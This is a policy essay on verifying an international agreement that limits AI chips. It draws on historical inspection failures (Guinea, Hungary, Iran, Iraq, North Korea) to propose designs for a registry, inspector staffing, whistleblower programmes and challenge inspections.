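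Nobody has established whether the officials took bribes or followed instructions. Within days of the secretariat's visit, Guinea's minister suspended the two people who ran the CITES office, but they kept their jobs in the forestry directorate. OCCRP's *Guinea Orders Legal Action Over Rosewood Export Fraud* reported that Guinea had ordered legal action. By February 2025 Guinea had given no details of proceedings against those involved, according to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2025), and the secretariat advised keeping the trade suspension. An inspectorate that finds false chip entries may face the same uncertainty. It could learn something from whether the government prosecutes senior people and opens its files, though a government can also punish a junior official to protect itself.

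### How Hungary resold used carbon credits

In Hungary, the government itself openly misused the records. European companies could cover some of their emissions with credits from climate projects in developing countries. They surrendered these credits to their governments, which were supposed to take them out of use. In March 2010, Hungary sold credits that its companies had already surrendered (REKK, *The recycled CER cabaret*, 2010). Probe International (2010) put the sale at 1.7 million credits for nearly €20 million.

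Hungary could do this because it had a large surplus of another kind of emission unit from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It retired some of those units in place of the used credits. Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) notes that this was not in itself illegal, and that the credits sold for slightly more than the surplus units would have.

The contract barred the buyer from bringing the credits back to the EU, where companies could not use them a second time. Later buyers resold some of them there anyway, and the largest European exchanges suspended trading. The EU then changed its rules, but ENN, an environmental news service, reported that European governments still held about 100 million used credits that they could in theory sell elsewhere.

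Hungary's sale was government policy and probably lawful, so prosecution was no remedy. An audit of the totals would not have helped much either, because Hungary had retired a unit for every credit it sold. A chip agreement could leave a similar loophole. If it required State A to scrap 50,000 chips without specifying which ones, State A could destroy 50,000 obsolete chips and keep its best ones. The agreement should therefore list the chips to be scrapped by serial number, and no one should ever be able to reopen the registry entry for a destroyed chip.

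### Iran and the IAEA's confidential documents

Moving the records to an international body takes them away from officials like these, but makes the body's own staff and files targets. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said this had happened a few years earlier. Asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized, Grossi said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments.

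Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections. The IAEA did not explain how Iran had obtained them.

Iran rejected the finding in a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the accusation slanderous, said the agency had presented no proof, and demanded that the agency withdraw it. Iran also objected that much of the wider report relied on fabricated material from its enemy, Israel.

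Outsiders cannot check evidence the IAEA has not published, but the agency had little to gain from admitting that it had failed to protect its own files, which makes the finding more credible. A similar earlier report, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), described Iranian officials who obtained IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, wrote notes on them, and discussed falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors came. It relies on papers that Israeli intelligence acquired in 2018, so Iran's objection applies to it more directly.

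A leak like this could ruin a chip inspection. Suppose that 50,000 of State A's million registered chips are not at their declared addresses, and inspectors plan to ask for 59 chips picked at random. On average, about three of the 59 will be absent (59 × 0.05 ≈ 3). If State A sees the list a week early, it can bring those three back and leave the other 49,997 where they are. The inspectors will find all 59 and wrongly conclude that the register is accurate.

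Inspectors could draw the serial numbers to check after arriving at the site, so that there is no list to steal beforehand. If staff from several countries contributed random numbers to the draw, no single person could know or fix the choice in advance. The inspectorate would still hold files on unexplained shipments and suspected buildings, and State A could use these to prepare excuses or move its chips if it obtained them.

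Spies can get such files without recruiting anyone. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, from a car parked next door. A registry would have to guard against intruders and careless member governments as well as disloyal staff.

### American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq

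After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments, which it also depended on for equipment and intelligence. For years, Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States.

In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the teams of UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons programs. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the United States had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never went back.

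The spying made Iraq's convenient accusation against the inspectors true, made it harder for other governments to defend them, and set a precedent that the next host could cite. It does not explain Iraq's obstruction, which had begun years earlier and had served to hide real weapons programmes.

Fear of compromised staff would damage a chip registry by deterring honest states from joining. China might be willing to declare every chip and still refuse to join if it expected American staff to copy the addresses of its data centres for use in a cyberattack or an air strike. The United States would worry about Chinese staff for the same reason.

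Compromised staff are a bigger problem under direct international custody than under national accounting, because a spy inside the inspectorate could reach every member's detailed records and not just what an inspection needs. However, a dishonest government that keeps its own accounts can read them without a spy.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would get nothing in return. That seems the right rule for chips too, since an inspectorate that refused all tips would miss hidden sites. However, intelligence agencies may share less when they get nothing back.

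### Staff that rival states could accept

The inspectorate should employ its own staff and pay them well enough that they don't need a second income. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Such a rule gives the agency grounds to dismiss a spy, but it can't protect an inspector whose parents live under the government making the threats. Kikuchi argues that anyone with access to a nuclear plant could become an insider threat if terrorists took their family hostage, however carefully the employer had vetted them.

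Mixing nationalities on an inspection team helps because its members have different governments to fear. A Chinese inspector is unlikely to help hide American chips, or an American inspector Chinese ones. The team has to include nationals of rival countries, because a team from five countries that all depend on the United States for their defence would not reassure China.

Rotation is less clearly useful. The OPCW normally limits professional staff to seven years, which makes it harder for a host state to cultivate an inspector over a whole career. But staff who must leave need another job, often with their own government, and may want to please it in their last year or two. Rotation also deprives the inspectorate of experienced staff and gives every member state a steady supply of former staff who know how it works. Moving inspectors between countries every year or two, while letting the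 good ones stay in the organisation, would keep most of the benefit.

Requiring approval from people who answer to rival states is probably the most promising control. In Guinea, both required signatories worked in the same directorate, and nothing stopped an official from issuing a permit with only one signature. A chip registry's software could block anyone from closing an entry, deleting a site or changing an owner until staff from two opposing groups of countries had each signed with their own key. State A would then need an accomplice among its rivals' citizens to make any of these changes.

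A rival could also withhold its signature out of spite and block thousands of legitimate updates. The software could mark any change still unsigned after two weeks as disputed and show it to every member, so that delay would attract attention without stopping the registry.

Limiting each person's access would reduce the damage that a compromised official or staff member could do. Staff who match shipments need serial numbers and sellers' names but not addresses. An inspector needs the address of one site, and only on the day of the visit. The system should record who opened each file, and could vary the wording slightly in each reader's copy so that a stolen copy could be traced to that reader. But people who see only fragments may miss a pattern, such as the same serial number appearing in two countries. Software can search for patterns that somebody anticipated, but a small group with wider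 access would still have to look for the rest. That group would be the obvious target for recruitment, so its members should work in pairs drawn from rival states.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

None of these staffing rules covers the officials and engineers inside State A, who know the most. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and two of them, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, are ways of reaching these people. A third layer also relies on people, through national intelligence agencies. The other three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

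Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, whereas people could probably get round the hardware layers until research has made substantial progress. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. The effectiveness of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic, judging both methods likely to be effective even against well-resourced states.

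A rough calculation shows why a repressive host justifies the more cautious view. Suppose 50 people know about State A's hidden chips, and each has a 1% chance of reporting them in any year, independently of the others:

*Chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%*

Over three years, the chance that at least one person speaks out rises to about 78%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance of doing so to 0.1% a year, the overall chance falls to about 5% in one year and 14% in three. A government can achieve much of this reduction by choosing loyal staff, monitoring their phones and keeping their families in the country. These estimates also overstate the inspectorate's chances by assuming that each person decides independently, since one public arrest could silence everybody.

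An insider who defects can expose what a state has hidden but may be killed for it, as happened in Iraq. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the country's weapons programmes. After he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large store of hidden documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. He returned to Iraq the following February and was killed within days.

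In November 2002 the Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to question Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported that by early March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, though many observers had taken the reluctance as a sign of guilt. An inspectorate should treat a refusal as weak evidence of hidden chips, because in a country where people fear their government, an employee with nothing to hide may also refuse.

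A chip registry would make tips easier to check. An informant in Baghdad had to convince inspectors of a long and complicated story, whereas an engineer in State A could send a photograph of a single chip's serial number. If that number was not in the registry, the inspectorate could ask State A about that specific chip. A rival could forge a photograph, so a reply signed with the chip's secret key would be better evidence, at least for imported chips whose keys State A never had.

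The programme would have to operate outside the host's reach. Engineers could make contact while travelling abroad, and the agreement could promise asylum to informants and their families. The programme could also pay rewards, and even 1% of the value of the 50,000 chips would be $20 million. Large rewards attract invented stories, but investigators could easily reject many of them by checking serial numbers. Similarly, the copy that the Moscow whistleblower gave to anti-doping investigators was useful because they could compare it with other records.

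State A's best response would be to let fewer people know what the hidden data centre was for. If software ran most of it and only ten people knew its purpose, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of any report that year would be less than 10%.

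## What happens when inspectors are kept out

A tip about a hidden data centre is useful only if inspectors can visit the site, and the host state controls visas, roads and entry to the building. If State A can stop the inspectorate from checking its 50,000 chips, it does not have to falsify anything about them. It can also restrict access gradually, starting with steps that existing agreements allow.

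### Lawful and unlawful restrictions

Iran's safeguards agreement follows the template for states without nuclear weapons, so it is a fair guide to what most governments are allowed to do. The table draws mainly on the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

| Restriction | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a named inspector | Lawful, but the IAEA's board can act if repeated refusals impede inspections |
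| Delay | The state may send escorts, but they must not hold inspectors up, and it must issue visas as quickly as possible |
| Closing part of a site | Lawful in unusual circumstances, if the state promptly agrees with the IAEA on another way to do the job |
| Exempting military uses | Lawful for uses other than weapons, if the state reports how much material is involved |
| Withholding camera recordings | A breach if the camera is there under this agreement; other cameras depend on other promises |
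| Expelling all inspectors | A breach for as long as the state belongs to the NPT |
| Seizing inspectors' documents | A breach of the inspectors' legal immunity |

A state can seriously obstruct inspections by lawful means. It has 30 days to answer each time the IAEA proposes an inspector, so rejecting five candidates in a row could leave a post empty for five months. The agreement doesn't specify how many rejections are too many. For the first inspections, if the state and the IAEA can't agree on inspectors within 30 days, the IAEA appoints temporary ones. A chip agreement could usefully extend that rule to every later vacancy.

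### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran gave the IAEA much more access than its safeguards agreement required. For example, the IAEA could continuously monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then dropped its commitments one by one, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the rest, along with the Additional Protocol.

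The cameras kept running at first, but Iran held the recordings. When this temporary compromise expired in May 2021, hardline members of parliament demanded that Iran delete the footage, according to The Iran Primer, but the government extended the compromise. In September it agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides (IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021)). An Iranian envoy said in Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* that the IAEA would not see the recordings until the 2015 deal was fully restored.

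Under this arrangement, IAEA inspectors could still have watched the missing months later if Iran had handed over every recording with both seals intact. But a single lost recording would leave a gap. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the four cameras there, and PIR Center, a Russian research institute, notes that Iran did not hand over that camera's storage device.

In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, and its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that this continuity cannot be restored.

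Iran then used its right to reject inspectors, withdrawing approval from several enrichment experts in September 2023. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the step as disproportionate but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Two years later, 122 IAEA inspectors still had approval to work in Iran, so counting inspectors would have been a poor way to measure the damage.

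Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, so Iran did not cause the initial loss of access. On 2 July, however, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran's compliance.

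By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones, according to the Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, published by WDEF. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more. In the quarter before November's board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

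The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for the day the bombing began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, puts it at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. It can no longer confirm:

- how much enriched uranium Iran has, or where it is
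- whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium, or separating plutonium from used fuel
- how many centrifuges Iran has
- the condition of any declared facility except Bushehr

Iran's list of declared facilities includes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran announced on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing of Iran started that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A chip registry could easily end up with a similar entry, for a data centre that its owner declared on time but no outsider has seen.

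### Iran's reasons

Iran argues that it can't safely open sites its enemies keep bombing. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The second round of attacks began less than four weeks later. In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the damaged sites would stay closed until there was an agreed protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Iran's president has since said the country would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

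The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The agreement's text supports this. In unusual circumstances, it requires the two sides to find another way for the IAEA to do its work. The Cairo agreement seems to have been such an arrangement, and Iran cancelled it.

Iran has withheld documents that it could provide without anyone visiting the bombed sites, so danger there doesn't explain why it has withheld them. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information at an office in Tehran, and a report on where the uranium is would require no visit at all. But a government that expects a third attack has an obvious reason not to write down where its uranium is, particularly when it accuses the IAEA of helping its enemies.

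An honest government that fears an attack may behave much like one with something to hide. The IAEA has handled this well in Iran by reporting what it cannot verify without accusing the country of building a bomb. A chip inspectorate should do the same, and the agreement could also weaken the excuse for keeping inspectors out by forbidding attacks on declared data centres. India and Pakistan have such a pact for their nuclear sites and have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992.

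### Expulsions in North Korea and a car park in Baghdad

North Korea has expelled inspectors twice. After the dispute over its undeclared plutonium, it agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and told the inspectors to leave. The inspectors had been monitoring about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out its second test the following month.

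North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, shortly after the first expulsion. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that one day was enough because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993, before suspending that earlier withdrawal. A chip agreement should not let a state count notice from an earlier withdrawal attempt, and it should keep inspectors in place until the full notice period ends.

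When a state expels inspectors, other governments at least know exactly when the checking stopped. After North Korea expelled its inspectors, they had nearly four years before its first nuclear test, though they failed to prevent it. By contrast, State A would need only about a week to complete a large training run with 50,000 H100s.

Seizing documents is a narrower way of obstructing inspectors. In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found a large collection of papers on Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi officials seized some of the papers. When the team found a second set and refused to give it up, Iraqi guards would not let the inspectors leave the car park with it. More than 40 people stayed there for four days, giving interviews by satellite phone. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the UN Security Council threatened to enforce its demands.

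The inspectors won because the Security Council was united and Iraq had just lost a war. A chip inspectorate might have neither advantage, so its inspectors should avoid carrying the only copy of any record. They could send each serial number and photograph abroad as they recorded it, so that State A would gain very little by seizing their laptops. State A could still jam the connection, but that would itself be a sign that something was wrong.

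### How an unchecked register decays

While inspectors are away, seals can preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken monitoring that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes electronic seals that continuously monitor a loop of cable, often fibre-optic, around a container and log every opening.

This works well for uranium in storage but poorly for chips in use, because technicians have to open the racks to make repairs. A register of working chips stays reliable only if somebody keeps checking it. Suppose that State A shuts inspectors out, and that every month 2% of its chips move, break or give way to newer ones. (A company that replaced its chips every four years would reach about 2% a month from replacements alone.) After 12 months, the share of entries that still describe the last confirmed state is:

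*0.98^12 ≈ 78%*

| Months without access | Entries that still hold | Entries out of date, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 114,000 |
| 12 | 78% | 215,000 |
| 18 | 70% | 305,000 |
| 24 | 62% | 384,000 |
| 36 | 48% | 517,000 |

The inspectorate would not know *which* 78% still held, so it could not fully rely on any single entry.

The calculation describes ordinary wear and tear in an honest state. A dishonest state could move 50,000 chips the day after the inspectors left. The old register would still be 95% accurate, but the other 5% would cover the chips that inspectors most need to find. Confidence that nobody has cheated can therefore disappear much faster than the table suggests.

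When inspectors return, they have to count again because, according to the glossary, only checking the material itself can finally settle a doubt about a seal or camera. For chips on the old register, the main difficulty is the amount of work. State A would list the 215,000 changes it had made in a year, and inspectors would draw one random sample from those and another from the entries it reported as unchanged.

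When inspectors return, a recount cannot show how many chips a factory made while they were away. If State A's factory produced 10,000 chips a month, it could make 50,000 unregistered chips in five months without inspection. The IAEA has this problem with Iran's centrifuges. It can count those that Iran shows it, but it has no record of how many Iran made after the monitoring cameras were removed.

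### What each custody system keeps

Under national accounting, the inspectorate would have only State A's last report, which may be up to two months old under the nuclear timetable. State A would hold the detailed records and could rewrite them during the months without inspections, then present a consistent history when the inspectors returned.

Direct international custody gives much better protection when inspectors are kept out. The international body would have every company's entries up to the day it lost access, and State A would have to explain each difference between those entries and what inspectors later found. National accounting could protect almost as well if State A had regularly published cryptographic commitments to its detailed records.

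Direct reporting would also give earlier warning. If 40 companies normally reported every week and all stopped at once, the body would notice within days. A national authority that reported every 90 days, as in the MIRI draft, could say nothing for nearly three months without being late.

Neither system could confirm anything new, apart from imports that foreign sellers had recorded. Under direct reporting, State A might tell its companies to carry on as normal. Reports of sales, repairs and scrappings would arrive on time, and the register would look complete, although nobody outside State A could check them. The registry should therefore show, next to each entry, the date when someone outside State A last confirmed it. Readers could then see the confirmed part of the register shrinking.

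### Exemptions for national security

Democracies restrict inspectors too. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no general right to refuse an inspection, but the 1998 American law that put it into effect lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. No president is known to have used the power, but doing so would probably break the treaty, and rivals of the United States could cite the law as a precedent.

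The United States can keep IAEA inspectors out of a weapons laboratory without breaking any commitment. The NPT does not require it to accept inspections, and when it volunteered its civilian plants, it excluded activities of direct national security significance. States without nuclear weapons have a much smaller exemption. Iran, for example, could take uranium out of safeguards for a submarine reactor, but it would have to tell the IAEA how much was outside and put the uranium back under safeguards when it returned to peaceful use.

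Any chip agreement will face demands to exempt classified data centres, and the United States may well be the first to ask. The demands can be sincere, since inspectors might learn which intelligence agency uses a building or how much computing power it has. But suppose State A had 100,000 chips in classified sites that inspectors could not enter. It could secretly add another 50,000. If inspectors asked about a chip missing from an ordinary data centre, State A could say that the chip had moved to a classified one. It could also train a forbidden model at a classified site on chips it had truthfully declared.

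Limiting the number of exempt chips would help less than one might expect, because even 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about ten weeks.

A better compromise would be to keep the work secret but not the number of chips. Inspectors could record serial numbers at the gate as chips went in and came out. Occasionally they could count the racks inside, after staff had covered the screens and put away papers. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this kind of compromise *managed access*. It should protect most secrets, because a serial number reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. But the serial numbers would not reveal a forbidden training run either, so the agreement would need a separate check on how the exempt chips were used.

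### Special inspections and why the IAEA avoids them

The IAEA can use a *special inspection* to reach places outside its routine access. These inspections have no fixed notice period, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1992), but the IAEA needs the state's agreement to enter an additional location. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the board or to arbitration, and the board can demand immediate action if the matter is urgent.

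In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010), who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department, counts only two attempts at a special inspection. In 1992 inspectors went to Romania to investigate plutonium experiments from the time of Nicolae Ceaușescu, its overthrown dictator, and finished within months. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see further sites in North Korea, which refused. Time's *Bomb Brigades* describes these sites as two buildings suspected of storing nuclear waste. Special inspections therefore worked when a new government had no reason to protect the old one, but failed when the government had something to hide.

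The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reports about half a dozen special inspections in the 20 years before 1992. The counts probably differ because an extra visit to a plant that inspectors already knew about also counts as "special", while Heinonen seems to mean only the more intrusive kind.

Part of the reluctance comes from the IAEA's own board, which decided in the early 1990s that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only". Heinonen complains that some people took this to mean never. He thinks the board meant that such inspections would be rare because most states cooperate. He wanted one in Syria, at the site of the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but the IAEA never asked for it. A request is a public accusation, and if the state refuses, everyone sees that the agency can't force its way in. This may explain the caution, but using a power less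 often will make each use look more hostile.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can ask for an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it.

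Under the draft AI treaty in If Anyone Builds It, a challenge inspection would need a majority of a 15-member council, or eight votes if everyone took part. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. That is much better than the Security Council's own rule, but a large chip exporter with seven reliable allies on the council could still block any inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, seems safer, provided that each state can request only a few inspections a year, so that rivals can't use them to harass each other.

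Chemical weapons inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice, and the host can take up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them inside the perimeter, for a total of five days. Meanwhile, the host must record vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors can check departing vehicles once the inspectors reach the perimeter. Chips leave no residue for inspectors to find later, so inspectors should be watching a data centre's exits within hours, even if the argument about what they may see inside takes days.

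No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since it took effect in 1997, even in Syria while its declaration was plainly incomplete. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, finding nothing, or receiving a challenge in return. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how much. An inspectorate that has never carried out such an inspection may also do it badly the first time. A chip agreement could schedule a few each year at random, so that being chosen would not imply an accusation.

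### When refusal itself is the violation

If inspectors must prove cheating before a state faces any consequences, a state that is cheating has a reason to keep them out. Nuclear safeguards partly solve this problem. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report the country to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, even without proof that any has.

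The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors had lost access nearly 15 months earlier. Russia and China voted against the referral, arguing that it had no legal basis, and both can veto any action by the Council. A similar referral in 2006 led to sanctions, so referral can have consequences, but only when the most powerful states agree.

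Under a chip agreement, refusing inspection could itself trigger some penalties without a vote. Suppose State A closed a data centre with 42,500 chips to inspectors and did not reopen it within three days. The registry would mark all 42,500 as unaccounted for, and every member would have to stop selling chips to State A until inspectors had counted them. State A would then lose access to other members' chips even if inspectors never learned what was in the building. The threat would be weaker against a country that made most of its own chips, and exporters might be tempted to ignore the rule for a large customer.

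Anti-doping rules sensibly distinguish refusals from accidents. An athlete who refuses a test normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping, but an athlete who is not at home when the tester calls breaks the rules only if it happens three times in 12 months. A chip agreement could likewise avoid treating a government as a cheat when a fire or flood keeps inspectors out of a data centre. An attack like those on Iran could excuse it for much longer. The agreement could then require a substitute within, say, two weeks, such as bringing a random selection of chips to a safe place for inspectors to examine. If the state refused the substitute as well, the penalties would apply.
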